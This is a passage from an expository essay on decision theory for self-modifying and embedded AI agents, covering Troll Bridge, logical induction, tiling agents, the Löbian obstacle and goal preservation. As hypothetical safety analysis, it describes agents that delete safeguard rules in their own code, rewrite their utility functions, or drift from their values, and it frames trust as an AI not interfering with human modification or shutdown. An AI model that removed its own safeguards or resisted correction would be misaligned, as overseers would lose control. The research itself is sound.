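Proof-based UDT has several other limitations. It needs an oracle that can report whether any given statement has a proof, which no computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. A more serious limitation is that the method needs certainty. If the result of every policy depends on a coin toss, there is no proof that any policy leads to a particular outcome, so the algorithm chooses the first policy in its list by default. PA may also be too weak to prove what happens when other agents are searching for proofs about this one. Even with every proof it needs, the agent writes 1 against the human who writes 9 in Slepnev's game.

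### What the repairs cost

The chicken rule works by preventing the agent from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen calls this "crippling one's own self-knowledge" and finds it unappealing. A seed AI that could edit its own code might also delete the rule, since it would never expect to use it, unless it understood what the rule was for.

The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action whose probability is zero. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may make the probability of such actions only infinitesimally greater than zero. The agent's estimates for those actions would then still be about strange circumstances, like the robot's estimate for going right.

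A more practical remedy from machine learning is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. Its estimates then rest on experience, provided it can't predict when it is about to experiment. If it could, it might treat the experiments as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from experiments that others can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might go well for the agent, since the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might not think a single anomaly worth punishing. But if the agent concluded that stealing is worthwhile and adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

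Some experiments also can't be repeated. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski points out that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of pressing the button at each decision, it would have about a 63% chance of pressing it within a million decisions. The agent needs to judge the button correctly without trying it, which again requires a sound way to reason about actions it doesn't take.

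### Troll Bridge

The repairs can also cause a new version of the original error. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if all goes well, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10.

In the version for proof-based agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and wades if it finds nothing better. The following argument can then be carried out in PA.

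1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it also has a proof that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing gives −10.

A proof that crossing gives −10 would therefore make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, and the agent wades.

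This caution is understandable in an agent that acts only on proofs, because PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. A commenter made the agent's reasoning sound quite sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, which means I'm inconsistent and the bridge will blow up.

The defence is much less convincing for an agent that can weigh risks. Demski gives such an agent the chicken rule for probabilities, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. If the agent thought the probability of an explosion was p, crossing would be worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, so it should cross whenever p is below one half. But the agent accepts what it can prove, and a similar argument from Löb's theorem makes it certain that crossing gives −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion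 gave only −0.000001. An agent that explores at random has the same problem if the troll also punishes random crossings.

A simple learning program that doesn't reason about proofs can do better. If it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses, collects 10, and keeps crossing. It does badly only when it crosses as an experiment.

Demski compares the agent's mistake to bad reasoning in chess. A player should work out where a move leads before deciding that only a fool would make it. If she instead assumes that making the move would show she had lost her mind, she will expect to play the rest of the game badly and reject the move for that reason. The comparison seems right for the agent that weighs risks, because its only evidence that crossing is foolish is that it doesn't cross.

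Garrabrant conjectured that proof lengths could distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges this with a universe much like Troll Bridge. One action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action yields 5.

Demski's own proposal, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, begins with a betting argument. If an agent's estimate of what an action would lead to differs from its conditional expectation given that action, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Demski concludes that the two numbers should be equal, as in EDT. But the agent could learn its estimates of consequences separately instead of calculating them from the conditional expectations, under constraints that make the two match in real situations. The two could still differ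 inside a hypothetical argument.

On Troll Bridge, this blocks the proof early. Suppose the agent has proved that crossing is bad. Its separate estimate for crossing may still be 10, in which case it crosses for an ordinary reason and the troll leaves the bridge alone. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski hadn't constructed such an agent when he wrote this in 2021, and the hard part is the constraints that would make the two sets of estimates agree.

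He doesn't expect trolls to be common. The dangerous cases he could think of might involve alien superintelligences tricking an AGI that people had built, and these weren't high on his list of concerns. He and Garrabrant also don't predict that intelligent machines will leave $10 bills on the table. They point out that people take the $10 without difficulty, yet nobody can write down a general account of the reasoning that makes this the right choice. The puzzles therefore support Bensinger's claim that people misunderstand something basic about decisions more than they support any forecast of how an AI would fail.

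### Logical induction

Much of the trouble so far comes from agents that are certain of everything they can prove, so a better theory of logical uncertainty might help. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty. Suppose that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, but you haven't calculated it. "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, since both are mathematical truths. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so probability theory requires you to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

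The leading alternative comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

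If the reasoner kept pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents, a trader could sell a share in each and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents a share. The prices therefore have to move towards 10 cents, assuming no fast method predicts the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this standard. They prove that a logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit, that it learns many patterns in mathematics well before it can prove them, and that it comes to know its own current beliefs without paradox.

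They acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, that it doesn't decide what to think about, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

A logical inductor doesn't provide the missing counterfactuals either. As it learns that it never takes a certain action, the price of "I take this action" moves towards zero, and there is no general guarantee that its probabilities conditional on such an event make sense. Demski reports in *Troll Bridge* that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each crossing, until it finds the proof and stops. Logical induction also fits badly with updateless choice of policy, which would have to rely on the inductor's earliest and least informed prices.

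*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea directly to choices. It starts with an offer that leads a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. One option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would know which option it was going to take, and so would see that the other was better.

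Their agent faces such choices repeatedly and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short. The agent's own expectations must not be too high on average. If a hypothesis promises 1/2 for the first option, the rewards never fall short, so the agent must come to expect at least 1/2. Only the first option ever pays that much, so the agent learns to take it almost every time.

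This works even though Oesterheld and colleagues never define what reward an untaken option would have given. They avoid the problem of logical counterfactuals instead of solving it. The drawback is that the agent learns only by acting, and its good behaviour is guaranteed only in the long run. It also considers only the reward from the present choice and ignores how that choice affects later ones. A seed AI can't learn in this way whether to make an irreversible change to itself.

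### Universal agents that predict themselves

Another approach is to put AIXI inside its world, most simply by having it predict its own actions along with everything else. AIXI normally treats its actions as given and predicts only what the environment sends back. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which treats actions and observations as a single sequence produced by an unknown program.

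Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple world in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule. No computer program could generate these sequences, and an adversary would have to choose them. AIXI isn't computable, so its behaviour lies outside the set of programs it considers, but nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a sequence. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they always add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic, computable world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this works for worlds with an element of chance.

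Predicting its own actions also changes joint AIXI's decision theory to a form of EDT. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that made the action likely, so the action counts as evidence about what kind of world it is in.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop this into a theory of agents that live among other agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that contain it, and predicts both what it will observe and what it will do. Its own choices give it information about agents that think similarly, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself, as other EDT agents do.

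They argue that a preference for simple explanations leads to this sort of reasoning. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes only a little more than 1,000. An agent that gives more weight to shorter programs, as AIXI does, therefore starts out expecting others to resemble it to some degree.

For its predictions to become accurate, the agent must give some probability to the true universe from the start. This is difficult when the universe contains other agents of the same kind. Adding the second agent's policy to the first agent's hypotheses may change the first agent's best policy. We then have to add that new policy to the second agent's hypotheses, which may change the second agent's policy, and so on. Earlier researchers avoided this regress for AIXI with "reflective oracles", which can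 answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Reflective Universal Inductor also avoids it, and can predict universes containing agents that use it.

These are substantial results about how agents can predict one another without an infinite regress, but they help less with actions that an agent never takes. The agent learns to predict what actually happens, but it may get no evidence about what would follow from the alternatives. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents end up doing almost as well as possible according to the agents' own beliefs, but need further conditions to show that those beliefs reflect the agents' real similarities. Agents that reason this way would presumably also share EDT's weaknesses, such as paying in Evidential Blackmail.

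Wyeth and Hutter favour the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, partly because a program could approximate it more and more closely. They think its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A seed AI rewrites itself largely because its time and memory are limited and a better design would use them more efficiently. An agent with unlimited computing power wouldn't have that reason to build a smarter successor, and would never have to decide whether to trust one.

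## When can an agent trust the successor it builds?

Because a seed AI has limited computing power, it must decide whether to trust a smarter successor whenever it changes its own code. The simplest way to analyse such a change is to treat it as building another agent. The old program, or parent, writes a new one and switches it on, and the new program makes the decisions from then on. It makes little difference whether the new program overwrites the old one or runs on another machine. Either way, the parent needs a reason to expect the successor to use its abilities to serve the parent's goals.

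Demski and colleagues define trust as one agent having the chance to modify another and preferring not to. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them doesn't want its later versions to lose them, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. Properties seldom tile alone, because one may depend on another. If an AI keeps a safety rule only because it checks its plans carefully, the careful checking has to tile too.

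The same definition applies to trust between people and machines. People can justifiably trust an AI if they wouldn't want to change its decisions even after understanding how it makes them. An AI trusts people, in this sense, if it doesn't want to interfere when they try to modify it or shut it down.

### Approving a mind one can't predict

*Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov. IBM's programmers didn't know which moves the program would make. If they had, they could have played those moves themselves. But they understood how it searched through possible games, and this gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so effectively.

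A parent is in the same position with a successor smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore proposed the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, under which a parent must be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. In a formal argument, the parent may use general statements such as "every action the successor takes will be safe", but may not check those actions one by one. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the subject by Fallenstein and Soares, presents reliable reasoning of this kind as one part of keeping an intelligence explosion aligned with human interests.

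The principle rules out the easiest guarantee, which is to simulate the successor in every situation and check the results, because a parent agent that could do that wouldn't need the successor.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2003, is the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself only for good reason. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher uses axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function. It looks for new code together with a proof that switching to that code now has higher expected utility than carrying on as before. When it finds them, the machine switches. The new code may replace any part of the old, including the proof searcher.

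Suppose the machine has an hour of work left, and a rewrite of its code would take five minutes and speed up everything afterwards by 20%. The remaining 55 minutes would then yield as much as 66 minutes of the old code, so making the rewrite is better than keeping the old code. But the machine also has to prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one, as long as its axioms are correct.

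He acknowledged that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, however good it is. For a complicated program in an uncertain world, that might be nearly all of them. The design also takes for granted an answer to the main question about decision theory. The machine compares what would happen if it switched with what would happen if it didn't, so its designers have to supply an account of counterfactuals in the axioms. (Recent coding agents that borrow the machine's name test their changes instead of proving that they help.)

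Another difficulty arises when the new code will itself act on proofs. To show that the switch is worthwhile, the machine must show, before it knows what those future proofs are, that acting on them will turn out well.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff made this difficulty precise in a draft that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). They model self-modification as a series of agents, each of which approves building another much like itself.

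Suppose the parent has a goal G and reasons in a formal system T, such as Peano arithmetic with some axioms about the world. It takes an action b only after proving in T that b leads to G. The parent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule in the same system but finds proofs faster.

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that it will take an action b only if T proves "b leads to G".
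2. To approve the successor, the parent must prove that whatever the successor does will lead to G.
3. The parent can't predict the successor's actions, so it needs a general principle: for any b, if T proves "b leads to G", then b does lead to G.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that it can prove anyway.

The parent could therefore approve the successor only if it could already prove that every action open to the successor leads to G, in which case the successor wouldn't need to choose carefully. Although the parent has found nothing wrong with the successor, it can't fully endorse the successor's reasoning because it can't fully endorse its own.

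A parent can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system than its child. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. A parent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a child that reasons in T₉, which can approve a grandchild that reasons in T₈. After ten generations, the latest descendant reasons in T₀ and can't approve a child of its own. Giving the first parent all of these systems at once doesn't help, because its child would still have to use a particular one, and later generations would step down from there to T₀.

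In practice, an AI need never reach the bottom layer. A short program can list the axioms of a system with 10¹⁰⁰ layers, enough for a million rewrites a second until long after the last stars had burned out. Engineers also routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every program. The Löbian obstacle is therefore a weak reason to expect that self-improving machines will stop improving.

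The model seems to leave something out. An AI should presumably become better at mathematics as it improves, but in this model each generation has to accept a weaker logic than its parent's. Two AIs that different people built to reason in the same system couldn't trust each other's reasoning at all. The number of layers also has nothing to do with how reliable the reasoning is, since a designer picks it at the start.

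### Ways round it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present two constructions, each with an endless sequence of agents. Each agent can prove that activating the next one is right, and the strength of their logic never falls below a fixed level. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls both constructions clever but thinks they have "a nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. Weaver's own solution to the problem of successors has that flavour too, and illustrates what the phrase means.

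Weaver starts with simpler cases. In one, a machine is allowed to take an action once it has proved a statement A. It builds an assistant to search for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that A is provable, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

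The designers could fix this case by letting the machine act whenever it knows that A is provable. But suppose the machine needs to establish that a claim holds for every number n, and has proved only that each instance of the claim is provable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some formal system would let the machine conclude that the claim holds for every n. Weaver shows that no consistent system of the usual kind does.

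The system can prove that, for any number n, it could prove the claim "n is not the code number of a proof that 0 = 1". Either n isn't the code of such a proof, which a mechanical check would confirm, or it is, in which case the system is inconsistent and can prove anything, including the claim. If the system could conclude from this that no number encodes a proof that 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system.

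Weaver's remedy adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. The system may infer "A is assertible" from "A", but not the reverse. This makes it weak enough to avoid contradiction, yet it can still prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The designers then add a rule outside the logic that if A would permit an action, so does "A is assertible". The machine can now act on its assistant's report without reading the proof. The remedy works, but mostly by moving the act of trust to the designers, who let the machine act as if provable statements were true even though it never concludes that they are.

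A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because the agent that builds it has to vouch for all its future judgements at once. Weaver lets the first agent act if it can prove that its action makes "G is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The second agent must meet the same standard with κ₂, and the third with κ₃. Trusting a successor uses up one level, so each number must be one larger than the next, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end.

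Ordinary whole numbers can't satisfy the whole list of equations, because they would eventually reach zero. But they can satisfy any finite part of it if κ₁ is large enough. A proof can use only finitely many of the equations, so adding all of them creates no contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. This is the nonstandard part, and it resembles the system with 10¹⁰⁰ layers, but without a stated number of layers.

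A system that let agents trust their successors without limit would run into what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. In this paradox, an agent must ensure that a button is eventually pressed, but it has no deadline. It proves that tomorrow's version, which has the same goal and reasons the same way, will ensure this, so it leaves the button alone today. Every later version does the same, and the button is never pressed, even though each version had proved that it would be. The Löbian obstacle prevents this mistake, but it also prevents a lot of sensible delegation.

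It might be better to ask less of the successor. Weaver mentions that designers could forbid the AI to rewrite certain parts of its code, or allow the new agent to think but not act. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that researchers should revisit self-modifying programs, given progress in verification and language models, and would require every modification to carry a proof. If a fixed checker examines each proof line by line, nobody has to endorse in advance all the proofs the system might produce, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. Machines can now check proofs millions of lines long, which makes this far more practical than it was in 2013. However, the AI must not be able to rewrite the checker, and someone has to state the property that the proofs establish. It is easier to specify that a rewrite never sends data outside the building than that it leads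 to better decisions.

### Trust without proof

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need to be certain that its successor's conclusions are true. It can be 99.9% confident in them and build the successor if that looks like the best option. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that agents that reason this way tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport set out to prove that updateless agents do, and they present their results as mathematical sketches.

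Judging when an agent can trust its successor first requires a way to compare agents that rewrite themselves with agents that don't. Suppose one robot uses a soldering iron on its own circuits on Monday so that it will refuse all demands on Tuesday. A second robot only pretends to do this, undetectably, and refuses all demands on Tuesday because that was already its policy. The second robot follows the first robot's "effective policy", which has the same outward behaviour but no self-modification. If the original policy involves several rewrites, one finds the effective policy by replacing each rewrite in turn until none is left. This gives a definite answer only if rewrites always work as intended and never form an endless loop.

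The theorems also need a fairness assumption, because an environment could penalize agents for not modifying themselves. Under this assumption, called Policy Fairness, two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. It is a version of the fairness requirement that Yudkowsky and Soares place on decision problems.

The first theorem is that an agent following UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. This follows because every policy that involves self-modification has an effective policy that doesn't, and by Policy Fairness the two are equally good.

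"Strictly" leaves room for ties, so the agent might still rewrite itself if it rated both options equally. Policy Fairness also excludes the main reason a seed AI has for rewriting itself, which is that better code finds answers sooner and uses less memory. In the real world, this often affects the outcome. The theorem covers only changes to what the agent would decide, so it doesn't explain how an agent could safely accept the improvements that would make self-modification worthwhile.

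Demski and colleagues have a different complaint, that one part of the agent never really trusts another. A single calculation fixes every decision in advance, so the agent knows exactly what it will do later, contrary to the Vingean principle.

### Two theorems for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 is more promising, because it chooses a response to one observation at a time and can be unsure about its other choices. But it sometimes has a good reason to rewrite itself. The game with the red and green buttons pays $10 for pressing green twice and $5 for pressing red twice. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 20% chance that it will press green the second time. Pressing green now is then worth $2, and pressing red is worth $4. The experimenter erases the agent's memory but not its code. If the agent could also change its code to guarantee that it presses green next time, it would certainly do so, because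 pressing green now would then be worth the full $10.

The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, each action in that policy, taken by itself, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the best policy, but pressing green looks worse than pressing red.

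Given Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an action that modifies the agent. Suppose it did. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy would be just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the action this version takes in place of the modification would then have to look at least as good, so the agent couldn't strictly prefer the modification. Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this either, since the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it believes its own decisions are good.

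Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions, which require the agent to reason about how it decides.

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't set off further modifications.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Making a modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then acting later as it would have required.
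- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent considers the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later. It expects to do at least as well by taking the best first action and leaving the second to "whatever belongs to the best pair" as it would by naming both.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
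- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, though it needn't know which action UDT 1.0 will choose.

Suppose the agent is considering a modification that would fix its later action. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth the same as pretending to make it now and taking that later action anyway. This pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent loses nothing by leaving the second action of the best pair unspecified and expecting to choose it when the time comes. By Action Coordination, UDT 1.0 will choose that action on its own. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to do what UDT 1.0 chooses, so it gains nothing by supposing so. The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

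This is much closer to what the Vingean principle requires. The agent leaves its later self alone because it knows how that self will decide, and it doesn't need to know what the decision will be.

### Faith in one's later choices

The third theorem relies mainly on the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax. ("Argmax" means the option with the highest value, as opposed to the value itself.) Suppose this assumption fails for an agent that must choose between A and B tomorrow. It now rates A at 90 and B at 60, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's calculation will go wrong and favour B. Leaving the choice until tomorrow is then worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81, while a modification that fixes A today is worth 90, so the agent has a clear reason to make that modification.

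Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this sort of doubt by requiring the agent to value tomorrow's choice at 90 or more before making it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be without knowing what the move is, and they say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent must estimate the quality of its future actions as well as if it already knew what they were.

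The theorem was meant to explain why an agent would trust its later decisions, but under this assumption the agent already expects those decisions to be as good as the best ones it could name. That expectation is reasonable in easy cases, such as when someone who will be offered a choice between $60 and $90 tomorrow knows today that the choice will be worth $90. It is hardest to justify when the choice depends on a long calculation that nobody has done yet, which is when a smarter successor would be most useful.

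An agent that valued tomorrow's choice at 95 would also satisfy the assumption, so overconfidence would keep an agent from modifying itself just as well as accuracy would. An overconfident agent with a serious flaw can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for leaving itself unmodified.

There are two other weaknesses. The agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and the known ways of doing this without contradiction are not practical to compute. The agent also cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences. For that reason, Demski and colleagues expect that even the most realistic theorems of this kind will have to limit self-modification in some way.

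### When the successor has thought for longer

A successor usually differs from its parent because it has calculated more. This is a problem for an updateless agent, because holding its successor to the beliefs they both started with would waste most of what the successor worked out.

Demski and colleagues use a new version of counterfactual mugging to explain what they want instead. Omega's coin is biased by an unknown amount, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts. The stakes are still $10 and $100. If ten practice tosses all land heads, the chance of another head is 11/12, or about 92%, slightly above the 10/11 at which paying stops being worthwhile.

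Whether the agent should refuse depends on how Omega predicts it. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, the best policy is to learn from them and refuse. If Omega bases the reward on how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses it saw and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, ignoring them only when it has a particular reason to. Such an agent would normally want its successor to act on whatever the successor had worked out.

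Nobody has yet built this into a theory of agents that are still thinking. An ordinary updateless agent has a fixed list of possible observations, but an agent doing mathematics changes its beliefs without observing anything. Demski and colleagues propose treating all of the agent's beliefs as its observation. A logical inductor can't easily do this, because at any moment it assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any of those statements. Sam Eisenstat has devised a modified inductor that deals with the length problem, but the tiling theorem that should follow is still a conjecture.

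### Later attempts

Demski's second paper on the subject, *Communication & Trust*, followed in 2025. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski describes it as an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that never fail. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its calculations. This is more realistic, because a robot may alter itself as much by walking too close to a strong magnet as by taking a soldering iron to its own circuits.

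The "communication" in the title came from Garrabrant, who suggested after a conference talk that Demski could improve the theorems by letting different instances of an updateless agent communicate. According to Demski's working notes (abramdemski, 2025), the first informal proof was wrong, and he discarded several formal drafts. He used Anthropic's Claude 4 to help with the details, partly as an experiment. His project update also discusses successors that describe the world in concepts their parents lack. A parent can't check whether a successor shares its goal if the two have no common way to state it, and Demski hopes that Eisenstat's recent theory of concepts will help.

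*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to repair the third theorem by replacing the perfect self-knowledge it requires with errors that shrink as the agent learns. The errors come mainly from the agent misjudging how good its later choice will be, whether its choices fit together, and how it will decide. These three errors add up, so if they are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent can value a modification at most 0.035 above its best ordinary action. To argue that the average error goes to zero over time, the paper uses the learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test every hypothesis that promises more than they expect to get.

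One version of the result requires "branch independence", meaning that what the agent does in one situation is no evidence about what it does in another. In the paper's example of why this is needed, the agent chooses A or B now and X or Y later, with these payoffs.

| | Later action X | Later action Y |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Choose B now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B by 0.1 if the agent's later choice is the same after both. But an agent that follows A with Y and B with X gets 0.2 from choosing A and 0.8 from choosing B. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, because taking both boxes pays more whatever the opaque box contains, but agents who take both usually find that box empty. Branch independence therefore excludes the kind of connection between an agent's decisions that the logical decision theories were designed to handle.

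The paper offers two ways to do without it. The agent can settle for a policy in which its present action is best whatever it does later, though it may then miss a better policy that lacks this property. Or it can commit to trying every combination of actions repeatedly, but less and less often. It can do this without making any irreversible modification, by pretending to make the change and then acting as the change would have required.

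This use of Fine-Grained Fairness is ingenious, but both approaches guarantee only a long-run average. If an agent strongly preferred to rewrite itself on its first thousand decisions and never again, its average preference for rewriting would still go to zero. A seed AI might need only one of those decisions to do permanent damage. Each modification also changes only a single response, not how the agent forms beliefs. The paper lists a successor with its own separate beliefs as an open problem, and a smarter successor would have such beliefs.

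Demski has since turned to a similar question. *Abram Demski*, a MATS page about his mentoring of new researchers, describes a plan to study two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. He aims to find out when the first should trust the second.

### Which agents protect their own goals?

Other researchers studied self-modification through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to get as much reward or utility as it can. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a perfectly rational agent would change its own goals or behaviour if it could. They compared three ways for an agent to calculate the value of the future and found that the answer depends on which one it uses.

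Suppose a chess program gets a utility of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and has a 60% chance of winning. It could rewrite its utility function to give 1 whatever happens. It would then no longer choose moves in order to win, and its chance of winning would fall to, say, 5%.

| Kind of agent | How it judges the rewrite | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
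| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | 1 | 0.6 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, but without foreseeing that its play will change | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent, so it may rewrite by accident |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing that its play will change | 0.05 | 0.6 | Leaves itself alone |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only modifications that preserve good behaviour by its current standard. On this analysis, realistic agents will protect their goals, but the other two kinds may not, however intelligent they are. This contradicts the common claim that any intelligent agent will protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions share them.

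The proof depends on an assumption much like Policy Fairness, that the environment responds to the agent's ordinary actions and not to its modifications. This rules out predictors that read the new code, so the result doesn't apply to cases like Retro Blackmail. The proof also requires an agent that always finds the best option, which no real agent does.

### Small mistakes that accumulate

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens without that last requirement. They considered four ways an agent might fall short: it doesn't always choose the best action, its values differ somewhat from people's, its model of the world is inaccurate, or it gives the future the wrong weight relative to the present.

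Only the first kind of flaw can get worse as the agent modifies itself, and the damage may grow exponentially. This is because agents of this type discount the future. Suppose each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the agent sometimes accepts an option that is up to 1 point worse than the best. A loss 50 steps later counts for only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of its full size, so the agent might accept a rewrite that loses it about 194 points then, because today that looks like a loss of 1 point. An agent that couldn't modify itself would decide again at step 50 and could avoid most of the loss, but the one that rewrote itself has removed its ability to do so.

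This is a worst case, since the agent's mistakes may not fall where they do the most harm. The growth also stops once the agent performs as badly as possible. But the result shows that goodwill and near-perfect judgement aren't enough to make self-modification safe. An agent could start with exactly the right values and lose them through a series of rewrites that each looked almost harmless at the time.

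The loss from the other three kinds of flaw doesn't grow over time. For example, an agent with slightly wrong values still chooses perfectly by those values, so it builds successors that share them. These successors are no further from what people want, but the agent has no reason to build one that is closer.

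## Does the argument apply to AI systems made by training?

The theorems about successors all start with an agent whose decision rule somebody has written down, but nobody writes one down for a large language model. Developers train a network to predict text, reward it for good answers and finished tasks, and then run tests to find out how it behaves. Much of the case for decision theory dates from before this method became dominant, when MIRI itself hoped to build AGI from explicit principles. If no programmer chooses the AI's decision rule, it's reasonable to ask how a better theory of decision rules would help.

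### Too late, and about the wrong systems?

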